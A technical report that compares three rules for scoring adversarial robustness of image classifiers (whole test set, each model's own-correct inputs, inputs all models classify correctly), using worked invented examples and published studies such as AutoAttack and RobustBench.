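# Comparing adversarial robustness across models on inputs that every model classifies correctly

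## Three ways to score the same attack results

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. It is usually a photograph with a faint pattern added, which looks the same to a person but makes the model return a different label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs and cites adversarial examples against spam filters from as early as 2004. A model's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct on such inputs.

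To compare the robustness of two models, researchers attack both on the same test set (a collection of inputs with known right answers) and count the inputs each model still classifies correctly. But models make mistakes even without an attack, and two models seldom make exactly the same ones. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat an input that one of the models got wrong before the attack.

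One rule scores each model on the whole test set and counts inputs it misclassified before the attack as failures. Another scores each model on its own-correct set, the inputs that model classified correctly before the attack. A stricter rule uses only the common-correct set, the inputs that every compared model classified correctly before the attack. All three are in current use, and they can rank different models first on the same attack results.

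### The attack and its budget

An evaluation sets a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Without one, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D measures the distance between them and ε is the budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 4.

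In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker computes which small changes to the pixels would most increase the model's error on the true label, applies those changes, brings the image back within the budget if they exceed it, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and must rely on its responses to queries.

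In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an altered input on one model, the source, and then tries it on another, the target. Computing the input requires no access to the target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied purifiers, which are defences that try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. At a budget of 4/255, attacks they computed through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average.

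A robustness figure means little unless it is reported with the attack and its budget. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and if it does, Carlini and colleagues suspect a bug in the attack. They also stress that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed on inputs where this one failed. When two models differ by a few points under one attack, part of the difference may come from how well the attack suits each model, whichever test inputs are used.

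### Right before, right under attack

A model answers each test input twice, once on the clean version and once on the attacked version, and each answer is right or wrong. Suppose for now that an input the model gets wrong before the attack counts as a failure, even if the model gets the attacked version right. Then three counts describe the whole result: N, the number of test inputs; C, the number the model gets right before the attack; and K, the number of those C it still gets right under attack.

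The standard rates are all ratios of these counts:

- Clean accuracy is C/N, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. The other N − C inputs are its clean errors.
- Attack success rate is (C − K)/C, the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors.
- Retention rate is K/C, or one minus the attack success rate.
- Robust accuracy is K/N, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and under attack.

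Since K/N = (C/N) × (K/C), it follows that

**robust accuracy = clean accuracy × retention rate.**

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state the same identity. It holds by construction in their set-up because they attack only the inputs that the model classifies correctly, then divide the number still classified correctly by N. Robust accuracy therefore combines accuracy before the attack with resistance to it. A model that classifies 60% of inputs correctly and loses none of them under attack has a robust accuracy of 60%, as does a model that classifies 80% correctly and loses a quarter of those.

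Names and denominators vary from paper to paper. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies attacks on radar target recognition, calls the attack success rate the "fooling rate" and averages it over classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies audio attacks on models that take in sound, video and text, divides by the number of originally correct predictions so that the model's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the attacker's score. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) studies attacks on a model's stored parameters rather than its inputs, but it also scores each model only on the inputs that model originally classified correctly. Its stated reason is to make defences with different clean accuracies comparable.

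*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports robust accuracy over the test set as its headline figure, alongside clean accuracy. Its diagnostics, which follow an attack step by step, instead use 3,000 inputs per model that the model classified correctly before the attack, because inputs it already got wrong would distort the averages. In the paper, a model with only ordinary training got 0 of 10,000 inputs right under attack at both budgets tried, so it fails completely under every scoring rule. The choice of rule matters for models that lose some but not all of their accuracy under attack.

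Wang and colleagues define attack success as the number of wrong answers under attack divided by the size of the evaluated set, so a reader has to check which inputs that set contains. If it were the whole test set, every clean error would count as a success for the attacker. This doesn't happen in their evaluation because they use a common-correct set, which contains no clean errors. Someone who used the formula without that filter would be measuring a different quantity under the same name.

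The numerator can also vary. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for decision models that handle text and images, tests several altered versions of each input and reports two rates, both over the inputs that the model originally got right. The sample-level rate is the share of inputs for which at least one altered version causes an error, while the candidate-level rate is the share of all altered versions that cause an error. If each of ten inputs has five altered versions and exactly one of the five causes an error, the sample-level rate is 100% and the candidate-level rate is 20%. Only the sample-level rate fits the definition above, because it counts each input once, as either still classified correctly or not.

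### When an attack repairs a mistake

The identity depends on the convention that an input the model misclassifies when clean also counts as a failure under attack. In practice, a model sometimes misclassifies the original input but classifies the altered one correctly. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible outcomes into five states. The study covers image corruptions and photographs of screens and prints, not optimised attacks, but the same states apply to both.

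| State | Before | After | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | k |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | h |
| Correction | wrong | right | r |
| Persistent error | wrong | the same wrong answer | s |
| Changed error | wrong | a different wrong answer | w |

Clean accuracy is h + k and robust accuracy is k. Accuracy on the altered inputs is r + k, because it also counts the corrections, r. So if a paper runs the model on all the attacked inputs and counts right answers, the identity has an extra term: accuracy on attacked inputs = clean accuracy × retention rate + r.

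The attack success rate is h/(h + k). A common shortcut instead divides the fall in accuracy, h − r, by clean accuracy. This gives (h − r)/(h + k), so each correction cancels out one harmful flip and lowers the result. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured the error in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using 36 vision models and 19 attacks for which they had both the clean and the altered images. Across the 684 combinations of model and attack, the shortcut understated the attack success rate by an average of 3.09 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.93. In their tests, it still ranked the models consistently.

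Their attacks, such as geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, were not tuned against the particular model. That probably matters because a white-box attack that pushes an image away from its true label should seldom push it onto that label by accident. A transfer attack could do so more often, because the attacker computed the change on a different model.

Without the paired answers, the two accuracies may only narrow the attack success rate to a wide range. Wei and colleagues give limits on the number of inputs a model gets right both times. If it gets a right before the attack and b right after, out of n, that number lies between a + b − n (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. A hypothetical model might be right on 600 of 1,000 inputs before the attack and 420 after it. If the attack corrected no errors, all 420 were right both times and the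 attack success rate is 30%. If it corrected all 400 clean errors, only 20 were right both times and the rate is 96.7%. Such an attack would be very strange, but the two accuracies alone do not rule it out. With 900 right before and 450 after, the range is only 50% to 61.1%, because there are just 100 clean errors to correct.

Corrections, inputs that a model misclassifies when clean but classifies correctly after the attack, are not evidence of robustness, so there is good reason to leave them out of robust accuracy. Any budget allows the attacker to leave the input unchanged, which is enough to succeed when the model already misclassifies it. A correction therefore means that the attack procedure did worse than doing nothing.

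Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues note in passing that many papers require the original input to be classified correctly and some do not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions. One counts any altered input that changes the model's prediction, which includes harmful flips, changed errors and corrections, where the attack fixed a wrong answer. Another counts any altered input whose predicted label differs from the original's true label, which includes harmful flips and both kinds of remaining error. The third compares the model's answer with the true label of the altered input, which for small changes is almost always the same as the original's. The definitions nearly coincide for a highly accurate classifier, as they point out, but differ more for a model that is wrong on 40% of clean inputs.

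### A thousand inputs, scored three ways

In this invented example, two models, A and B, face the same 1,000 inputs under the same attack budget. Before the attack, A classifies 900 inputs correctly and B classifies 600. Both are right on 570, only A on 330, only B on 30, and neither on 70. An input that a model gets wrong before the attack counts as a failure for that model throughout.

| Before the attack | Inputs | A still right under attack | B still right under attack |
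|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 570 | 399 | 405 |
| Only A right | 330 | 51 | 0 (clean errors) |
| Only B right | 30 | 0 (clean errors) | 15 |
| Neither right | 70 | 0 (clean errors) | 0 (clean errors) |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 420 |

On the whole test set, A's robust accuracy is 450/1,000 and B's is 420/1,000. The identity gives the same figures, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for A and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for B. On the own-correct sets, the attack breaks 450 of A's 900 inputs but only 180 of B's 600. On the common-correct set, it breaks 171 of 570 for A and 165 of 570 for B.

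| Scoring rule | Denominator | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, whole test set | 1,000 for both | 45.0% | 42.0% | A, by 3.0 points |
| Attack success rate, own-correct sets | 900 for A, 600 for B | 50.0% | 30.0% | B, by 20.0 points |
| Attack success rate, common-correct set | 570 for both | 30.0% | 28.9% | B, by 1.1 points |

A higher robust accuracy is better for the model, and a higher attack success rate is worse. Depending on the score, A wins narrowly, B wins by a wide margin, or B leads by six inputs out of 570, which is close to a tie. The models and attack results are the same in every row.

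The 20-point gap is the outlier, and it comes almost entirely from testing A on 330 inputs that B had already misclassified without any attack. On the 570 shared inputs, the attack succeeds against A 30.0% of the time. On the 330 inputs that only A classified correctly, it succeeds on 279, or 84.5%. Including those inputs raises A's attack success rate from 30.0% to 50.0%. Only 30 inputs were classified correctly by B alone. The attack succeeds on 15 of them, and including them raises B's rate from 28.9% to 30.0%.

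The same 330 inputs, which only A classified correctly before the attack, also determine the whole-test-set result, but in A's favor. Under attack, A gets 6 fewer inputs right than B on the shared set and 15 fewer on the inputs that only B had classified correctly, but 51 more on the inputs that only A had, so it leads by 30 overall. Without those 51, A's robust accuracy would have been 39.9%, lower than B's.

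With everything else fixed, A ties B on the whole test set if it still classifies 21 of the 330 inputs correctly under attack. To tie B on attack success over the own-correct sets, it has to classify 231 of them correctly. Between those two numbers, A is more robust by the whole-test-set score and B is more robust by attack success. The common-correct result stays the same throughout because it excludes these inputs.

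The width of that interval depends on clean accuracy. By the identity, A is ahead on the whole test set when its clean accuracy times its retention rate exceeds the same product for B, whereas the own-correct comparison uses only the retention rates. If the two models had equal clean accuracy, that factor would cancel and the two rules would always give the same order. The common-correct rule could still give a different order, since two models with equal clean accuracy can be right on different inputs.

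The three rules differ in this example in how they treat the 330 inputs that A classified correctly before the attack and B did not. Whole-test-set scoring counts the 51 that A still got right under attack in its favor, own-correct scoring counts the 279 that A lost against it, and common-correct scoring leaves out all 330. Someone choosing a model to deploy would get 51 right answers from A on these inputs under attack and none from B. Someone studying what the attack does can learn nothing about its effect on B from them, because B was wrong before the attack began.

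## The case for attacking only inputs that every model classifies correctly

Under the common-correct rule, an evaluator drops an input for every model if any model misclassified it before the attack. Researchers who study transfer attacks have used this rule since at least 2016, but mostly to compare attacks. It serves a different purpose when comparing models.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the model pool and each model's preprocessing.** An architecture's name is not enough. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks, note that recent pretrained weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the older ones. Image size matters too, since resizing can change a model's answer.
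2. **Run every model on the unaltered inputs** and record which answers are right.
3. **Intersect the correct sets.** For models f₁ to fₙ, the common-correct set is S = {x : fᵢ(x) = y for every i}, where y is the true label of x.
4. **Draw a random sample from S** if attacking all of it would take too long.
5. **Attack every model on the sampled inputs**, with the same attack and budget. In a white-box test, each model gets its own altered version of each image. In a transfer test, every target gets the same altered image, which the attacker computed on the source.
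6. **Report the attack success rate with the pool, the size of S and the size of the sample.** Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, do most of this. They list their seven models and state that 19,025 images survived the filter, about 38% of the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

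No model misclassifies a clean input in S, which simplifies the metrics. Each model's robust accuracy on S equals its retention rate, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs it misclassifies under attack. There are also no cases where an attack turns a wrong answer into a right one.

### Why every model should start out right

The simplest argument is that an input the model already misclassifies needs no attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, assume in their definition that the model classifies the original input correctly, because otherwise the attacker's problem is trivial. Including misclassified inputs also distorts the average size of the change an attacker needs, pulling it down because the smallest change needed is zero when the model is already wrong.

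That argument supports attacking each model only on the images that model classifies correctly. It gives no reason to exclude an image from model A's evaluation because model B misclassifies it.

Own-correct sets test the models on different images. A model that classifies more images correctly usually gets some harder ones right too, and those may be easy to attack. In the invented example with 1,000 inputs, that alone accounted for most of a 20-point gap. If all the models are tested on the same images, any blurred subject or ambiguous label is part of every model's test.

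Only the difficulty that the models share cancels in this way. If two models classify an image correctly, one by a wide margin and the other barely, the attack will probably break the second model first. That difference stays in the scores, and arguably should, since a narrow margin on a clean image is one way for a model to lack robustness.

A shared list also lets the evaluator compare outcomes input by input. Suppose two models start with 500 shared inputs, and under attack A still classifies 300 correctly while B classifies 320 correctly. Those totals could arise in different ways, which only the paired results can distinguish. B might be correct on all of A's 300 inputs and 20 more. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, all 20 would favor the same model only about once in 500,000 trials. Alternatively, A alone might be correct on 120 inputs and B alone on 140.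 Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four, so B's lead could easily be luck.

Scoring on the whole test set also gives every model the same inputs, so it allows the same paired comparison. But some of the disagreements between models then come from mistakes on unperturbed inputs, and an evaluator studying the attack has to separate those out first.

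Transfer attacks add a reason of their own. To say that an attack transferred, a researcher has to show that it fooled the source and then fooled the target as well. If the target was wrong from the start, its wrong answer is no evidence that the altered image did anything. If the source was wrong from the start, the attacker never had to fool it. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, write the condition into their measure. For m inputs that models i and j both classify correctly, the transferability from i to j is

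t(i, j) = (number of the m inputs whose altered version, computed on i, makes j wrong) / m.

Ozbulak and colleagues likewise count a transfer only if both models classified the original correctly.

This condition applies to pairs of models, so it doesn't by itself require every model in the pool to be right. Mahmood and colleagues choose a separate set of 1,000 images for each pair. Filtering by pair keeps more images available, but two entries in the table can be based on different images, so the argument about equal difficulty no longer covers comparisons between entries. This probably matters little on CIFAR-10, where their eight models have clean accuracies from 92.8% to 99.1%. On ImageNet the range is 74.5% to 85.4%, and the sets of eligible images can differ much more from pair to pair.

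*The Scissors Effect* (2026), a study of when randomly resizing images helps a transfer attack, accepts filtering out misclassified images for some purposes only. It lists three sets of images over which the attack success rate could be calculated: all images, those the target model classifies correctly, and those both the source and target models classify correctly. It says that claims about how well an attack performs should use all images, while claims about the geometry of the models' gradients (the directions in which small pixel changes raise the error) should leave out images the models misclassify even without an attack.

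### How the rule entered transfer-attack research

Liu and colleagues tested how well attacks transferred between five ImageNet classifiers, three of them ResNets of different depths. They randomly selected 100 images that all five classified correctly. They explained that it is "less meaningful" to examine transfer between two models that cannot classify the original image. That reason concerns only two models at a time, but using the same images for every pair makes the results comparable across the whole table.

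The results give the share of altered images that the target model still classifies correctly, which on this set equals the retention rate. GoogLeNet correctly classified 5% of the images altered to fool VGG-16, while VGG-16 correctly classified 19% of those altered to fool GoogLeNet. The set has 100 images, so each percentage point is one image.

A year later, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gave the same reason in almost the same words. It used 1,000 images that all seven of its models classified correctly, at a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Four models had ordinary training, and three had adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. The paper introduced an attack that adds up the gradients from earlier steps to keep the changes to the image moving in a steady direction. When computed on Inception v3 and tried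 on Inception v4, this momentum attack succeeded on 48.8% of images, against 28.2% for a one-step attack and 22.8% for an iterative attack without momentum. The three attacks ranked in the same order on the other five models.

Researchers soon applied the rule to comparisons of models as well. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it to check their main results for 18 classifiers.

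In 2026, Wang and colleagues, the group that attacked purifiers, applied this rule in full. Unless they specify otherwise, each of their evaluations uses 500 samples that all source and target systems classified or answered correctly before the attack. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) is less specific. It follows what it calls common practice and selects 5,000 "correctly classified" ImageNet images, then computes attacks on two source models and tests them on 12 targets. "Correctly classified" could mean, for example, that both source models were right or that all 14 models were, and these would give different sets of images.

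The practice is not universal. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) assembled 190 models and dropped nine that were incompatible with at least one attack. It ran its attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on a standard subset of 5,000 ImageNet images. The collection included 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 alone, so under the common-correct rule, one model's mistake would remove an image for dozens of others.

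### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

In 2021, several groups asked whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The groups differed in which inputs they used for the comparison.

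Mahmood and colleagues used two rules in one paper. For transfer attacks, they used only images that both models in a pair classified correctly. For white-box attacks, they tested each model on images that it classified correctly, whether or not the other models did. They called the share that stayed correct "robust accuracy", which is a retention rate on own-correct sets in this report's terms. Under their two strongest attacks, every model scored 0%, so no choice of inputs could have changed the result.

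Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, did not filter their inputs. They defined the attack success rate as the share of samples whose predicted class differs from the true one, so every error on a clean input counted as a success for the attacker. They found transformers and Mixers (a third design, without convolutions or attention) more robust overall, but the pattern could reverse when the perturbation budget was very small.

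Clean errors can explain at least part of that reversal. At a budget of 0.1/255, PGD had a reported success rate of 41.1% against the large Mixer and 35.8% against ResNet-50, a convolutional network. But the Mixer misclassified 20.0% of these images before any attack, and ResNet-50 only 7.0%. If those images stayed misclassified under attack, PGD caused new errors on 21.1% of the images for the Mixer, or 26.4% of the 80.0% it had classified correctly. For ResNet-50, it caused new errors on 28.8% of the images, or 31.0% of the 93.0% classified correctly. By this measure the Mixer is more robust than ResNet-50, in line with the paper's overall finding.

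The same correction changes the transfer results more. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 had a reported success rate of 13.6% against the large vision transformer, which misclassified 10.7% of the clean images. If it still misclassified those images under attack, they account for most of the 13.6%, and the attack fooled the transformer on only 3.2% of the images it had classified correctly. For attacks computed on the transformer and tested on ResNet-50, the correction lowers the success rate from 30.9% to 25.7%. The corrected results strengthen the paper's claim that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers.

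These corrections produce own-correct rates. The published totals don't identify the images that both models got right, so they aren't enough to compute common-correct rates. The figures show how much of a reported success rate can come from images the model already misclassified before the attack, especially when the attack is weak or transfers badly.

### Comparing attacks and comparing models

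The early transfer papers compared attacks to find which works best against a given set of models. The same tables also show which model best withstands a given attack, if read across a row instead of down a column. The filter matters much less for comparing attacks than for comparing models.

Take one target that misclassifies a share e of the clean images, and suppose that attack j turns a further share hⱼ from right to wrong. If no attack corrects an error, then:

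- without a filter, the reported success rate is e + hⱼ;
- on the images the target had right, it is hⱼ / (1 − e).

For a fixed target, e is the same for every attack, so both formulas rank the attacks by hⱼ. Clean errors inflate every attack's number and shrink the ratios between them, but they don't change the order. The common-correct rule removes more images, the same ones for every attack. This could change the order if one attack did unusually well on the removed images, but the evaluator chose the images before running any attack, so the choice can't have favored an attack because of its results.

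The clean error rate, e, differs between two target models. Without filtering, the comparison is between e₁ + h₁ and e₂ + h₂, where h is the share of all inputs that a model classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies when attacked. A model can therefore appear less robust only because it makes more errors on clean inputs.

One table in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues can be read as a ranking of attacks or as a comparison of models. They use 1,000 fixed images, and their formula for success counts every wrong answer under attack, even on images the model already got wrong without one. Against one adversarially trained model, a basic iterative attack computed on ResNet-50 had a success rate of 39.7%, and one of the most effective gradient-based attacks reached only 49.7%. Against Swin, a vision transformer with ordinary training, the same two attacks reached 15.7% and 70.9%.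 The range is narrower for the adversarially trained model probably because it gets nearly 40% of the clean images wrong and the weaker attack adds almost no errors. Both columns give the same ranking of attacks, which is what the benchmark is for. But a reader who used the 39.7% and the 15.7% to compare the models would conclude that adversarial training had made the model less robust.

The distinction also helps with a striking claim in Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*. They drew 2,000 ImageNet images uniformly, two per class, and measured how many the targets classified correctly under transfer attacks from different sources:

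| Source of the attack | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinarily trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinarily trained models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The paper's main finding is that adversarially trained models are better sources of attacks. This finding rests on comparing figures within a column, where the targets and their clean errors are the same, so the lack of a filter affects it little. The paper also reports that attacks from adversarially trained sources work even better on adversarially trained targets than on ordinary ones, with accuracies of 13.16% and 26.58%, and suggests that these models share robust features and therefore a weakness. That comparison is across a row, where the targets differ. If the adversarially trained targets were less accurate on clean images, part of the 13.4-point gap existed before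 the attack.

So the filter is more useful for comparing models than for comparing attacks, but it is also less neutral between models. The choice of attacks doesn't affect which images enter the common-correct set, but each model's clean errors remove images from the test of every other model. Adding a model to a study can therefore shrink the set, and a single weak model can shrink it a lot. The earlier models' scores may then change even though the models haven't. Because a success rate on a common-correct set depends on the pool of models, copying it into a table with results from a different pool loses the main advantage of the rule.

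### The discarded images

Ozbulak and colleagues discarded about 62% of the validation set by keeping only images that all seven models classify correctly. They defend this choice by saying that it makes experiments on transfer "trustworthy". They add that leaving out images that are hard for at least one model limits what they have to consider and allows a "best-case analysis".

The objection is weak as far as the number of images goes. Attacking large image models takes a lot of computation, and Ozbulak and colleagues observe that most studies on ImageNet use only a subset for that reason. They attacked all 19,025 images that passed their filter, but the other studies described above that filtered ImageNet images attacked between 100 and 5,000 at a time. A researcher who can attack only 1,000 images loses no precision by drawing them from 19,025 candidates instead of 50,000.

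The kind of image left after filtering is a more serious concern, as the phrase "best case" partly implies. The filter removes every image that at least one model misclassified, so the remaining images are probably easier than the test set as a whole. Success rates on them may well understate how often the attack would work on all the images a given model classifies correctly, so they should not be used to predict how a deployed system will perform.

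Reporting clean accuracy next to the filtered result restores some of the information that the filter removes. Mahmood and colleagues report it beside their white-box results, so readers can see how often each model was wrong before any attack. But clean accuracy doesn't measure how well a model withstands attacks on images that only it classified correctly, which may be a large part of a more accurate model's advantage.

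## The case for scoring the whole test set

The case for scoring the whole test set is that users need right answers, and a wrong answer harms them whether or not an attacker caused it. If a car's vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car drives on, even if the sign was clean and the system simply misread it. Errors on clean inputs should therefore count against a model too.

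*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) defines robust error as the probability that a classifier gets at least one point within distance ε of an input wrong. The unaltered input is one of those points, so every clean error is also a robust error. When ε is zero, the two error rates are equal, so the curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows.

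### How AutoAttack and RobustBench keep score

Many published defences once looked strong because their designers had tuned the attacks badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

- **APGD-CE** is a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
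- **Targeted APGD-DLR** works the same way with a different loss. The gradient of cross-entropy can shrink to zero when a model is very confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The replacement loss doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients.

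An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, which matters because the attacks can break different images. On one defence for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the four attacks separately, and 18.5% under all four together.

Croce and Hein report both clean and robust accuracy on the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they use 1,000 images. Of 49 models without random components, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. Some of those papers used only a subset of the test set, so not every difference comes from the stronger attack.

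The software attacks only the images that the model classifies correctly, its own-correct set, but computes robust accuracy over the whole test set. In a sample run on RobustBench's software page, the initial accuracy is 92%, or 46 correct images out of 50. One attack breaks 19 of the 46, and the program reports a robust accuracy of 54%, or 27 out of 50. The attack success rate on the own-correct set can be calculated from the same log as 19/46, or 41.3%, but the program doesn't print it.

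In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned this procedure into a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. They also invite outside researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defence, in case AutoAttack has overestimated that defence's robustness. The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy and lists clean accuracy alongside. High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a good rank. In a version of the page from about late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an ordinarily trained model had the highest clean accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 table, 94.78%, and came last with a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

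### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

**robust error = natural error + boundary error.**

Natural error is the clean error rate. Boundary error is the probability that the classifier gets an input right but a change within the budget can push the input across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. No input counts toward both errors, so they can be added without double counting.

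In practice an evaluator estimates boundary error by subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy, which gives a lower bound. Applied to models A and B from the invented example with 1,000 inputs, the split looks like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Boundary error | 45.0% | 18.0% |
| Robust error | 55.0% | 58.0% |

Whole-test-set scoring uses the sum of natural error and boundary error. The attack success rate on the own-correct set is boundary error divided by clean accuracy, which gives 45/90 for A and 18/60 for B. The common-correct rule counts only the boundary error on inputs that both models classify correctly, 17.1 points for A and 16.5 for B, and divides it by the share of such inputs, 57%. Both conditional rules leave natural error out of the numerator, though it still affects which inputs the denominator includes.

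That omission is hard to defend from a user's point of view. B's natural error rate of 40% means it misclassifies 400 of every 1,000 inputs, whether or not anyone attacks.

### Clean errors at distance zero

Some evaluations have no fixed budget and instead find, for each input, the smallest change that makes the model wrong. They then report the mean or median size of these changes. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for attacks with no limit on the size of the change, since these should eventually succeed on every input.

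The definition of an adversarial example determines how this calculation treats an input that the model misclassifies without any perturbation. The input has a distance of zero if the definition covers every misclassified input, and is excluded if the definition requires the model to classify the original correctly.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models, P and Q, classify the same 11 images, with distances in units of 1/255:

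| | Clean errors | Distances for the other images | Median with errors at zero | Median without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Q | 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4 | 8 |

P is more robust than Q if clean errors count as a distance of zero, but less robust if they are excluded. The zeros lower the median, and Q has more of them. A model that misclassifies more than half of the clean images has a median of zero, however far the other images are from the decision boundary.

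Counting errors as zero keeps the median consistent with robust accuracy, because the median is then the budget at which half of all inputs have failed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) appears to use this convention. It reports the median "across all samples" next to accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and the figures for one CIFAR-10 defence make sense only if clean errors count as zero. That model classified 66.3% of images correctly when clean and 36.6% under a one-step attack, so about 55% of the images it first classified correctly stayed correct. The median over the correctly classified images alone should therefore be above 8/255, but the reported median is 0.017, or about 4.3/255.

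If misclassified images are assigned a distance of zero, the mean distance over the whole test set equals clean accuracy times the mean over the correctly classified images, just as robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the retention rate. A paper that reports an average distance without stating how it treats misclassified images therefore leaves out a factor that may differ greatly between models.

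### Classifiers that no attack can change

A classifier that returns "cat" for every image has a clean accuracy of 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. No attack can change its answer, so its attack success rate is 0% and its retention rate is 100%. No model can beat it under either conditional rule. Its robust accuracy is 10%, which fairly reflects its usefulness.

Anyone who checked this classifier's clean accuracy would reject it, but milder versions of the same effect can improve a serious model's score. In the earlier example, the attack broke 450 of the 900 images that A classified correctly, and B misclassified 279 of those 450 even without an attack. Suppose a new version of A also misclassifies those 279 without an attack, and nothing else changes. Its clean accuracy drops from 90% to 62.1%. Its attack success rate on its own-correct set also drops, from 50% to 171/621,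 or 27.5%, so it now looks more robust than B, whose rate is 30%. But the new version classifies exactly the same images correctly under attack as the old one, and fewer images correctly without an attack.

Robust accuracy stays at 45% throughout. A model can't raise it by failing early.

The common-correct rate doesn't change in this case either, because B's errors had already removed the 279 images. But the rule has the same weakness on shared images. If A misclassified the 171 shared images that it gets wrong under attack even without an attack, they would leave the common-correct set, and A's attack success rate would fall to zero.

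Training can run into the same problem. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called TRADES, which minimises a loss for clean accuracy plus a weighted penalty for answers that change near the training images. In a toy problem they give, putting ever more weight on the penalty leads to a classifier that always returns the same label, which would be a perfect solution if there were no term for clean accuracy.

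The toy problem also shows that scoring the whole test set can favour the worse classifier. Its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, cut into intervals of width ε whose true labels alternate. A classifier that labels every interval correctly makes no natural errors, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. The constant classifier is wrong half the time and no attack makes it worse, so its robust error is only 50%. But a shift of ε in this problem can change the true label as well as the prediction, so the score penalises the better classifier for correctly tracking a real change. This is a reason to choose a budget too small to alter what an image shows. A smaller budget wouldn't fix the conditional rates, which give the constant classifier a perfect score at any budget.

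Random answers cause a related problem for ratios of accuracies. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, measure robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. They warn that an untrained model with random outputs would be about equally accurate on both, so it would score 1 and could be considered completely robust to any common corruption, such as blur or noise. They therefore compare scores only between models with comparable clean accuracy, though in one comparison the clean accuracies are 69.4% and 73.3%.

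The paired attack success rate exposes a model that guesses at random, but not one that always gives the same label. If a model draws a fresh random label from ten classes each time, it gets about 10% of images right before the attack but only a tenth of those right again afterwards, so its paired attack success rate would be 90%. The constant classifier passes the test because its label never changes.

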